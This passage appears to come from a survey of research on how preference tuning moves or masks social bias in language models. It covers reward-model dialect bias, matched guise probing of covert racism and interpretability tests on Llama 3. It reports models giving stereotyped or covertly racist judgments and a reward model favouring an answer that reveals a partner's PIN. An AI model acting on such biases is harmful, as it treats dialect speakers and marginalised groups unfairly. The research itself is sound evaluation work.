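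The Borda count also differs from majority rule. If only 60% of the raters judged by warmth, the patronising answer would win 60% of its comparisons and the plain answer 70%. The plain answer would then rank first, even though most raters prefer the patronising one. If the refusal were removed from the data, the patronising answer would rank first. Which answers raters see can therefore determine which one training favours, even if no rater's opinion changes.

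Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while some lose advice they need in order to pay for college.

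The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The Borda count is not always worse than an average, though, because an average gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences, which can be dangerous.

To show the effect in real data, they used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both.

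The proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so disagreement produces a wide range. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate to 13.4%. This method correctly predicted which answer raters found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The same approach might flag answers that one group of raters finds demeaning, but this experiment tested only helpfulness and harmlessness.

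### Whose opinions a tuned model reflects

If raters' views enter the reward, a tuned model may resemble some sections of the public more than others. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of people in 60 US demographic groups, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

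For each question, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options with the distribution of each group's answers. Their score accounts for the order of the options and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. If everyone in a group picks the first of four options, "a great deal", a model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and one that always picks the fourth, "not at all", scores 0. The table gives average scores for two of OpenAI's models.

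| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (tuned model) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model was closest to moderates and to people with low incomes, while the tuned model was closest to liberals and to people with high incomes. But every score fell, so by this measure the tuned model moved away from all five groups, and least from liberals.

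Part of the reason is that the tuned model's answers had lost variety, with typically more than 99% of the probability on one option, whereas people within any group disagree. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with the most common answers of each political group, it matched liberals and moderates well. They describe the result as close to a caricature, with more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. Refusals do not explain the shift, since all the models had low refusal rates.

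The profile of text-davinci-003 fits what Ouyang and colleagues reported about InstructGPT's labellers, who were mostly young and college-educated and included almost nobody over 65. But this match is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models, which makes it hard to attribute the shift to the feedback stage. The base models, which no raters had shaped, also matched people over 65 poorly. AI21's tuned model kept roughly the same profile as its base models, so training on human feedback does not always move a model towards liberals' views.

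*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) disputes what such scores measure. It tested 43 models and found that their answers were more evenly spread over the options than those of any human population in the comparison, even after instruction tuning. A model with evenly spread answers will look most similar to the group whose answers are most even, whatever that group believes. This could explain why base models from different companies resembled the same groups. This explanation is harder to apply to text-davinci-003, because Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers were sharply concentrated.

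Telling a model which group to represent helped only a little. Santurkar and colleagues found that most models moved closer to a group when the prompt described it, but the differences between groups remained. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) found that even with such prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers differed significantly from those of every group tested, especially on contentious questions. Both studies used multiple-choice surveys, and the option a model chooses may not predict what it writes in a conversation.

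### Biases measured in reward models

Researchers can also test the reward model directly instead of inferring its leanings from a finished chatbot. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did this with controversial topics and found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. They could also systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and prompts that described a target group were not enough to correct this.

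Dialect is another source of error. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They started with 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompts and answers were in White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for what is often called standard American English. The researchers used a set of rules to translate both into African American Language. A reward model is accurate on a pair of answers if it scores the preferred one higher.

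All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model favoured a refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when it was phrased as "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

The models also scored mainstream English higher in general. Even when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 scored mainstream answers higher than answers in that dialect. Training on such rewards would teach a chatbot to answer in mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. Some users may prefer that. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Mire and colleagues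 argue that these speakers should have a say in which dialect a chatbot uses.

The translations are the main weakness. Reviewers rated one translation tool highly for preserving meaning but only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so some of the low scores may reflect awkward writing rather than dialect. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the preference for mainstream English was much less clear. Six models significantly favoured the mainstream version and nine favoured the version in African American Language. This test has its own problem, since most of the texts were social media posts and the models scored them without a prompt. The drop in accuracy concerns how well a reward model judges dialect, which is separate from any prejudice in the language model about the dialect's speakers.

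A reward model can also have biases that predate its training on preference data. Developers usually build a reward model by adapting an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that some of the original model's values persist. The researchers studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored hundreds of single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from lists that psychologists use to measure values.

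Reward models built on Llama ranked words about agency (individual goals and achievement, such as "success") relatively higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about communion (relationships with others, such as "love") relatively higher. The difference was medium-sized. The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included, on average, five about communion and none about agency. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama already differed in the same way, before any preference tuning, in the probabilities they gave these words.

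To rule out differences in data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. In other runs, reducing it substantially took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and 100,000 comparisons did not bring them level with the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team used a training method designed to preserve the original model's abilities, which may also have preserved its values.

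A base model's leanings can therefore reach a tuned model through both the reference model, which training penalises the tuned model for moving away from, and the reward model, which scores its answers. Recruiting more representative raters does not directly address either source. It is less certain how much these leanings affect full-length replies, because Christian and colleagues scored single words. They do cite earlier tests that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens.

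## Stereotypes under direct and indirect questions, before and after tuning

Preference tuning acts on the kinds of prompt in its data, so it could improve what a model says about a racial group when asked directly, yet leave the model's other associations with that group unchanged. Checking this requires a test that can reveal a racial stereotype without mentioning race. Dialect provides one, because listeners often guess a speaker's race from it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models by comparing African American English (AAE) with Standardized American English (SAE). They studied what the models predict about people who speak AAE, whereas Mire and colleagues had studied how well reward models judge answers in it.

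### How matched guise probing works

Sociolinguists have used matched guise experiments since 1960. Listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and describe each speaker. Because the content is the same, any difference in the descriptions reflects the listeners' attitudes to the accents or languages. *Matched guise probing* replaces the listeners with a language model and the recordings with written text.

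Hofmann and colleagues started with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into SAE. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", which is translated as "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says [text] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave each adjective on a list as the next word. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so refusals can't hide the result.

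For each adjective, they then compared the two versions of every tweet. Their preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), gives the formula for the association score of an adjective x over n pairs of tweets:

q(x) = (1/n) · Σ log( p(x | AAE version) / p(x | SAE version) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the AAE version of a tweet and 0.001 after the SAE version, the log ratio for that pair is 0.69. A positive score means AAE makes the adjective more likely, and a score of zero means dialect makes no difference on average. Because the score depends only on the ratio, an adjective doesn't score higher just for being common. Small changes in a prompt's wording can shift these probabilities unpredictably, so the researchers averaged the scores over several prompts.

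They also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The two sets differ in topic as well as grammar, as the posts of two job applicants would. This makes the test more realistic but mixes the effect of dialect with the effect of topic. Both versions gave broadly similar results, and the figures below combine them.

The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which American students picked traits from a list to describe ethnic groups. A 2012 study repeated the exercise and collected ratings of how favourable each trait is, from −2 to 2. "Cruel" is rated −1.81 and "brilliant" 1.86. For a direct test, Hofmann and colleagues used the same adjectives in prompts that call the person Black or white instead of quoting a tweet.

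Two measures summarise the results. *Favourability* is the average rating of the five adjectives that a model links most strongly to AAE (or, in the direct test, to Black people), with more weight on the stronger links. *Stereotype strength* is the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype of African Americans, minus the average for all other adjectives.

### What the models associated with the dialect

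GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are older models without preference tuning, linked AAE most strongly to the adjectives "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". These are less favourable than the traits participants chose in any of the Princeton studies, including the one in 1933. GPT-4, which has had preference tuning, gave very different results in the two tests. In the direct test, its top five adjectives for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". In the indirect test, its top five for speakers of AAE were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

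Hofmann and colleagues found that single features of AAE, such as "finna" for something about to happen or "be" for a habit, were enough to evoke the stereotype, and that texts with more of these features evoked it more strongly. Their tests with Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text indicated that a general bias against dialects, or against any text that departs from SAE, did not adequately explain the effect.

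The researchers then used the same tweets as the only evidence in imaginary trials. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the defendant's statement was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. For a defendant who had committed first-degree murder, the models chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. When the models matched speakers to jobs, they linked AAE least strongly with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most strongly with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. A tweet unrelated to the crime is not realistic evidence, so these results show that dialect can change a decision but not how often it would in practice.

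### GPT-3 compared with GPT-3.5

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3 (davinci), a base model, with GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), a tuned one. Santurkar and colleagues used the same two models in their study of opinions.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourability, direct test | −0.221 | 1.047 | below 0.001 |
| Stereotype strength, direct test | 0.135 | −0.119 | below 0.05 |
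| Favourability, indirect test | −1.146 | −1.029 | 0.6 |
| Stereotype strength, indirect test | 0.153 | 0.187 | 0.3 |

(The journal version prints the first figure as 0.221, without the minus sign. The preprint has −0.221, and only the negative value fits the test statistic that both versions report.)

In the direct test, GPT-3's top adjectives for Black people included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's were "brilliant", "passionate", "musical", "imaginative" and "artistic". In the indirect test, all of the top adjectives from both models were negative. A stereotype strength of 0.153 means that switching a text from SAE to AAE makes the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype about 17% more likely relative to the others, and a strength of 0.187 means about 21%.

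If tuning caused these differences, this is relocation, because the stereotype disappeared from direct answers but persisted in the indirect test. Hofmann and colleagues write in their discussion that models trained with human feedback exhibit stronger covert prejudice, but the increase from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that the hidden stereotype grew. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% interval for the change of roughly −0.03 to +0.10, which allows for anything from a modest fall to a rise of more than half. That interval reflects only the variation between nine prompts, because there is just one model on each side. Their other claim, that the gap between direct and indirect results widened, has better support, since it only requires the direct results to improve while the indirect ones stay roughly the same.

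It is also unclear whether human feedback caused the difference. In the preprint, Hofmann and colleagues say the comparison isolates its effect. But GPT-3.5 is a later generation of model, so the change is hard to attribute to the feedback stage, as with its shift in opinions. Supervised fine-tuning could also teach a model to speak well of a group that the prompt names.

Models can have this gap without any preference tuning. RoBERTa and T5 were not trained on human feedback, yet in the direct test their top adjectives for Black people were more favourable than those in any of the Princeton studies, while their adjectives for speakers of AAE were less favourable than those in the 1933 study. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and remove much of it when they filter the pretraining data, but do not filter for prejudice against a dialect. Preference tuning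 would then widen an existing gap. They add that common preference datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. A prompt that quotes AAE may then be like the sentence about the neighbour's laptop, which the reward left unchanged.

Hofmann and colleagues also report that larger models show less prejudice in the direct test and more in the indirect one. They sorted the models into four size groups, and their sample sizes imply that the largest group contained only one model. It must have been GPT-3.5, the only model of that size with the necessary probabilities available. The comparison with the largest group therefore can't separate the effect of size from that of tuning.

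### Tuning a single base model

A more controlled approach is to tune a base model and run the same tests before and after. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons and tested it with matched guise probing. They tried three preference tuning methods: DPO, ORPO and RLOO. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) learns from stored pairs, as DPO does, but it compares the odds of the two answers directly and needs no reference model. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is a form of reinforcement learning that, like GRPO, scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same prompt.

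The table gives average association scores in the indirect test for traits that people rate as unfavourable and favourable. A positive score means that the model links the traits to AAE. The last column is the unfavourable score minus the favourable one, which indicates how far the dialect tilts a model towards unfavourable traits. The final row is Llama 3 Instruct, the version that Meta tuned and released.

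| Model | Unfavourable traits | Favourable traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 |
| After DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 |
| After ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 |
| After RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 |

The base model already linked both kinds of trait to AAE, and more neutral traits scored close to zero. All three methods strengthened the link with unfavourable traits. AAE made these traits about 1.4 times as likely as SAE did in the base model, and about 1.7 times as likely after DPO. Barnhart and colleagues call most of the changes marginal because the overall pattern stayed the same, but also conclude that RLHF can sometimes amplify a covert bias. They report no significance tests for these averages and ran each method only once on this data, so the results are stronger evidence that the bias didn't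 shrink than that tuning increases it.

Llama 3 Instruct shows a larger difference than the base model between how strongly it links AAE with unfavourable traits and how strongly it links AAE with favourable ones. Its link with unfavourable traits is less than half as strong as the base model's, but its link with favourable traits disappeared altogether. Barnhart and colleagues note that the model associates the vast majority of traits with SAE, and they take this as a sign that Meta's training replaced one set of biases with another.

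The direct test doesn't follow Hofmann and colleagues' pattern either. After DPO, the average score linking unfavourable traits to Black people fell from −0.055 to −0.351. The score for favourable traits fell further, from −0.231 to −0.594, so the model linked both kinds of trait more strongly to white people. In every version of the model, the traits most strongly linked to Black people had a negative average rating. Because the direct test shows no clear improvement, these results don't fit the definition of relocation. However, the direct test is imprecise because it relies on a handful of racial labels, such as "Black" and "Caucasian", whereas the indirect test uses thousands of tweets.

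The tuning was also weak. Barnhart and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network fixed. To check the tuning, they had two reward models score 1,000 answers from each version. Only DPO raised both scores, and only by about a quarter of the difference between the base model and Llama 3 Instruct. ORPO raised neither. We can't learn much about what successful tuning does to a hidden bias from a method that barely changed the model's ordinary answers. The same applies to their run on another base model, Mistral 7B, where the associations hardly moved but the reward scores didn't improve either.

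Training for three passes through the data, or on comparisons from two other public datasets, left the general pattern in place. When Llama 3 went through supervised fine-tuning before DPO, its trait scores on matched texts shifted by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.175 without it. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning makes a model's biases more rigid. Developers normally do this step first, so the biases of most commercial models may also be more rigid.

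They also tried to address dialect in the training data by using GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate 74,806 samples from HH-RLHF into AAE. DPO on these samples changed the associations, but it made traits and jobs of all kinds more likely after AAE text. One might expect this from data that includes more of the dialect but no comparisons between fair and unfair judgements of its speakers.

### Tracking both kinds of bias during training

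In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on two small base models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and tested them every 100 steps rather than only before and after tuning. The training data came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues' indirect test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. People who pair "career" with male names faster than with female names may hold an association they wouldn't report. Bai, Wang and colleagues had already adapted this test to language models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). Zhao and colleagues gave a model ten words, five for each of two groups, and asked it to fill the blanks in a sentence such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family". They counted the answer as stereotyped if both blanks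 matched the stereotype. For the direct test, they filled the blanks with the names of the groups, as in "men relate to career as women relate to family", and asked the model how far it agreed, on a five-point scale. They counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as stereotyped.

As DPO went on, the direct score fell in both models, almost to zero in the 3B model, while the indirect score stayed within a stable range. This is the clearest demonstration of the pattern so far because it follows the same models through one training method, with no supervised fine-tuning in between.

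The tests' design allows other explanations. Every statement in the direct test was stereotyped, so a model that learned to disagree with any comparison of groups would score zero, whatever it associated with those groups. Testing it on statements that reverse the stereotype would show whether this happened. In the indirect test, a model that picked two of the ten words at random would match the stereotype 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and one that always picked a word from each group would match it half the time. Zhao and colleagues found that indirect bias was weaker in smaller models. If the 1B and 3B models started near these chance levels, DPO had little indirect bias to remove.

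The same concern applies to the results for six large tuned models, although these otherwise show a wide gap between indirect and direct scores. GPT-4o, for example, averages 0.75 across six topics in the indirect test and 0.08 in the direct one. But on race, the six models' indirect scores range from 0.27 to 0.46, which is no more than a model without racial associations could produce. Their indirect scores for gender and occupation are far above chance, between 0.73 and 1.00. Some models also gave stereotyped direct answers fairly often on this topic, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 0.55. The occupations came from US labour statistics that show large differences between men and women, so a model could agree with a stereotyped statement because it describes the workforce.

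Zhao and colleagues also tested base models of different sizes and found the gap between direct and indirect scores without any preference tuning. As the models and their training data grew, the direct score fell and the indirect score rose. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.03 on direct questions and about 0.72 on indirect ones. The tuned version's scores on the six topics average 0.21 for direct questions and 0.68 for indirect ones. If the base model's figures cover the same topics, Meta's tuning made the direct answers more stereotyped, the opposite of what DPO did to the small models. These results and those for RoBERTa and T5 mean that a large gap in a finished model is not by itself evidence that preference tuning produced it.

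### Seven recent models on seven tasks

These studies mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier, and each uses one or two types of question. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models: two from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 series, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. They used seven tasks and about 45,000 prompts to test for nine kinds of bias, including race, gender, caste, accent, health and political party.

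Kumar and colleagues' stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped answer. They report refusals separately. The table follows their grouping of tasks into explicit and implicit, which correspond roughly to direct and indirect. The averages give each of the seven models equal weight.

| Task | Class | Average score | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
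| Choose which of two people gets a role or resource | Explicit | 0.986 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| Say which of two sentences is more plausible | Explicit | 0.537 | 0.156 | 0.696 |
| Write a short comparison or story | Semi-explicit | 0.613 | 0.465 | 0.324 |
| Complete a sentence about a group member | Implicit | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.574 |
| Choose the group that fits a description | Implicit | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
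| Choose how a story continues | Implicit | 0.252 | 0.149 | 0.245 |
| Write two profiles and assign each person a role | Implicit | 0.625 | 0.483 | 0.070 |

The scores depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 looks biased against the stereotype on the plausibility task, but almost completely stereotyped when it chooses a group to fit a description. A developer who ran only one of these tasks could reach very different conclusions about the model depending on which one they chose.

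Kumar and colleagues go further and claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Their results for the decision task contradict this. One prompt asks which of two people from different castes the village elders should invite to a feast. On average the models refused 16.1% of such prompts, but when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. Any protection that tuning gave on this task therefore came from refusals. Averaged over all tasks of each kind, four of the seven models scored higher on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

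The gap that the researchers emphasise most is also in the unexpected direction. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on the decision task, which is explicit, and 0.574 on sentence completion, which is implicit. Its stereotyping therefore decreased when the question became less direct, even though its refusal rate fell from 22.9% to 1.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 better fits the claim that models stereotype more under indirect questions, with 0.156 on the plausibility task and 0.989 on the descriptions, but its score of 0.910 on the decision task does not fit.

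Some of these contrasts may come from the scoring. On the plausibility task, the sentence about the marginalised group always comes first, and choosing it counts as stereotyped. A model that tends to pick the second sentence would therefore appear to oppose stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues also treat 0.5 as neutral on every task, but this is correct only when there are two options. Random answers would score 0.33 when a model chooses between three ways to continue a story, and 0.25 when it chooses between four castes.

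GPT-5.4-mini, one of the seven models tested, also judged the answers on three tasks (stories, sentence completion and roles). It had the lowest stereotype score on all three, but on none of the four tasks scored by fixed rules. Scoring its own answers more leniently could produce this pattern. The researchers found good agreement between the judge and human annotators on 150 responses, but they don't report whether agreement was equally good for each model's answers. The gap of 0.426 that the paper emphasises compares a task scored by fixed rules with one that GPT-5.4-mini judged.

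Kumar and colleagues' implicit tasks aren't very indirect. Matched guise probing never mentions race, and Zhao and colleagues' test on race uses personal names. But Kumar and colleagues' descriptions task lists the groups by name, and the model has to choose the most logical fit for words such as "pure and sacred". In their role task, the instruction is to assign people "based on common societal perceptions", which is an explicit request for the stereotype. A model that complies shows that it knows the stereotype and follows instructions, but not whether it would act on the stereotype without such an instruction.

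### Refusing insults but not compliments

A clearer result is that the models refused to express negative stereotypes about race, caste and gender more often than positive ones. In the descriptions task, some prompts use negative words, such as "polluted" or "criminal", and others use positive words, such as "pure" or "refined". The models refused 13.6% of the negative prompts and 3.4% of the positive ones on race, 8.7% and 1.0% on caste, and 3.7% and 0.3% on gender. For accents, the rates were almost the same, at 1.7% and 1.3%. When the models did answer, they chose the stereotyped group nearly every time for both negative and positive descriptions.

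A model may therefore decline to say which caste is polluted but still name Brahmins, the highest caste in the traditional hierarchy, as the pure one. Naming the pure caste implies the same ranking as naming the polluted one, without insulting anyone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that RLHF penalises open insults but doesn't similarly penalise praise for a privileged group. Raters who object only to a crude tone could produce this result, as in the worked example of the polite stereotype. The study didn't examine any model's preference data, though, so this explanation remains untested.

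Tuning also doesn't block most negative stereotypes on this task. Even on race, the topic with the highest refusal rate, the models refused only 14% of the negative prompts. They did refuse negative prompts more often than positive ones, which they almost never refused.

Refusal rates also don't show how many answers were scored. The decision task had 2,478 prompts, and the number counted as answered ranged from 136 for GPT-OSS-120B to 1,361 for GPT-5.4-nano. Refusals averaged only 16.1%, so if each model received every prompt, most of the missing answers must have fallen into other categories that the score excludes, such as off-topic replies. GPT-OSS-120B's stereotype score of 1.00 would then be based on about one prompt in eighteen.

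Kumar and colleagues also suggest that developers pay most attention to the biases that existing benchmarks measure. Caste, which has one published benchmark by their count, averaged 0.727, and race, which has seven, averaged 0.606. But gender, with eight, averaged 0.654, almost the same as geography, with one, and the 95% intervals for caste and race overlap. They acknowledge that training data centred on Western countries could explain part of the pattern, and that they can't show that benchmarks cause lower scores.

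The study's title says that bias has been redirected, but the researchers tested no base models, so they did not measure bias before tuning. They treat the two Grok models, which rarely refused and had high scores, as less aligned systems. Both are finished products, however, and the study does not measure how much preference tuning either received. All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, a security company with a commercial interest in finding problems that standard tests miss. They have released their prompts and the models' outputs, so other researchers could run the same tasks on a base model and its tuned version.

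## What preference tuning changes inside the network

After preference tuning, a stereotype can disappear from a model's answers to one kind of question and persist in its answers to another, but testing the answers can't show how training produced that result. Tuning might have erased the link between a group and a trait, or left the link in place and changed when it affects the answer. A direct test would look the same either way, so researchers compare the internal workings of the base model and its tuned version.

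### How researchers examine a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each. The hidden embedding that Razin and colleagues studied is the final list.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic, from the activations. Training the probe gives each activation a weight, and the weights define a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more likely the text is to have the property. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

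Researchers use *activation patching* to test whether particular activations affect a network's output. They copy activations from one run into another and check whether the output changes. In a related technique, *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that breaks activations down into a few *features* from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, so the labels depend partly on judgement.

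### Race and colour in Llama 3

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) first tests outputs, using 9,232 prompts about three stereotypes that link Black people with negative traits, guilt and weapons. An indirect prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". The matching direct prompt asks how strongly the model agrees that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". The two kinds of prompt are similar in length, wording and content, so they differ mainly in how openly they state the stereotype.

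The researchers gave these prompts to the base version of Llama 3 70B and to Meta's tuned version. An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the direct statements and would pair "black" with the negative word half the time in the indirect test.

| Test | Unbiased result | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

After tuning, bias fell by 41 percentage points in the direct test and rose by 27 in the indirect one, and both changes are far larger than chance would explain. On these figures, tuning moved the bias rather than removing it. Hofmann and colleagues found only that a hidden stereotype persisted, whereas here the indirect score rose.

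Part of the increase may instead come from the tuned model performing the task more reliably. A base model has not learned to follow instructions, so some of its answers may be close to arbitrary, which would pull its indirect score towards 50%. Tuning would then reveal an association that the base model already had. Arbitrary answers could also partly explain the base model's 49.6% in the direct test.

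To look for a mechanism, Sun and colleagues examined the smaller Llama 3 8B. They suspected that the tuned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the prompt is ambiguous, and so treats the question as harmless. To check this, they wrote a second prompt that asks whether a placeholder word refers to race or color, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then ran the original prompts, saved the activations for "black" and "white" at each layer, and patched these into the second prompt in place of the placeholder's own. If the saved activations carry a racial meaning, "race" should become a more likely answer. The result is a *race-blind score*:

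score = average change in P("color") − average change in P("race")

Each average covers all layers. A positive score means that the activations represent a colour more than a race, and a negative score means the reverse. The researchers repeated the test with a prefix that marks the words as colours, and with personal names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of "black" and "white".

| Words in the prompt | Tuned, indirect | Tuned, direct | Base, indirect | Base, direct |
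|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black" and "white" | 0.188 | 0.005 | −0.022 | −0.051 |
| With a colour prefix | 0.189 | 0.096 | −0.022 | −0.030 |
| Personal names | −0.345 | −0.334 | −0.038 | −0.042 |

In the tuned model's indirect test, the plain words score almost exactly the same as words explicitly marked as colours, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.94 across layers. The names score strongly negative, so the tuned model can represent race when the context makes it clear. Another method, in which the model describes its own activations in words, gives consistent results. On indirect prompts, the tuned model produced 74.4% fewer descriptions involving race than the base model did.

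Sun and colleagues conclude that tuning made the model less aware of race. The base model's scores only weakly support this, because they are close to zero in every row, even for names that strongly suggest a race. The researchers interpret these scores as a sign that the base model represents both meanings. The base model could also just be bad at answering the second prompt. In that case, patching would reveal little about what its activations contain. The table is better evidence of how the tuned model interprets these words than of how tuning changed that interpretation.

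After tuning, the 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. The contrast that the internal tests are meant to explain is therefore much weaker in the 8B model, the one whose internals the researchers examined.

### Making the model read the words as races

If failing to recognise race causes the bias, helping the tuned model recognise it should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from a short text that labels them as races. They then substituted these for the original activations in the indirect prompts, ten consecutive layers at a time. The tuned 8B model's indirect bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the way to 50%. The link between "black" and weapons weakened most, from 90% to 57.5%, and the link with guilt least, from 100% to 82.5%. Substitutions in the early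 layers worked best, and those after layer 18 had little or no effect. Each of these measurements comes from only 40 prompts.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers used LoRA, as Barnhart and colleagues did, to train the model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about black and white receives an answer about race. Indirect bias fell to 42.4%. Training only the first 20 layers worked as well, but training only the last 12 left indirect bias at 58.7%.

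Bias on direct questions also fell, from 61.1% to 11.5% with early-layer training and to 0.5% with training in all layers. However, some of the fine-tuned models gave an answer less often. On the tests of side effects, the share of responses that made a positive statement relevant to the prompt without choosing an option rose from 0.7% before training to 3.7% with early-layer training and 16.8% with training in all layers. A bias score that counts these responses as unbiased would overstate the improvement.

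The fine-tuning data could also have reduced bias by teaching the model to discuss racial inequality. One example answer describes how Black and white employees experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. Training on such answers also teaches the model to read "black" as a race, and either lesson could make it avoid a stereotyped pairing. Substituting activations avoids this ambiguity because it adds no text about discrimination, but its effect was only about half as large.

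### Whether the association is racial

A more basic objection is that the indirect test may measure associations with colours. English uses "black" for many bad things that have nothing to do with race, as in "blacklist" or "a black mood", and many guns are black. When Sun and colleagues added the colour prefix, the tuned 70B model scored 93.6%, close to the 91.4% without it. With personal names, it scored 38.5%. If the model held a strong stereotype of Black people, we would expect it to appear with the names.

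The names score is below 50%, which could mean either that the model favours Black people over white people or that it declined some of the prompts. The measure counts every response other than the stereotyped one as unbiased, so a model that declined 23% of the prompts and split the rest evenly would also score 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues answer the objection by counting an association as biased whenever a reader could plausibly interpret it as racial, regardless of the sense the model used. That standard is reasonable for judging whether an output could offend or mislead. But it doesn't establish that tuning strengthened the model's associations with Black people, and the score for names is evidence against that.

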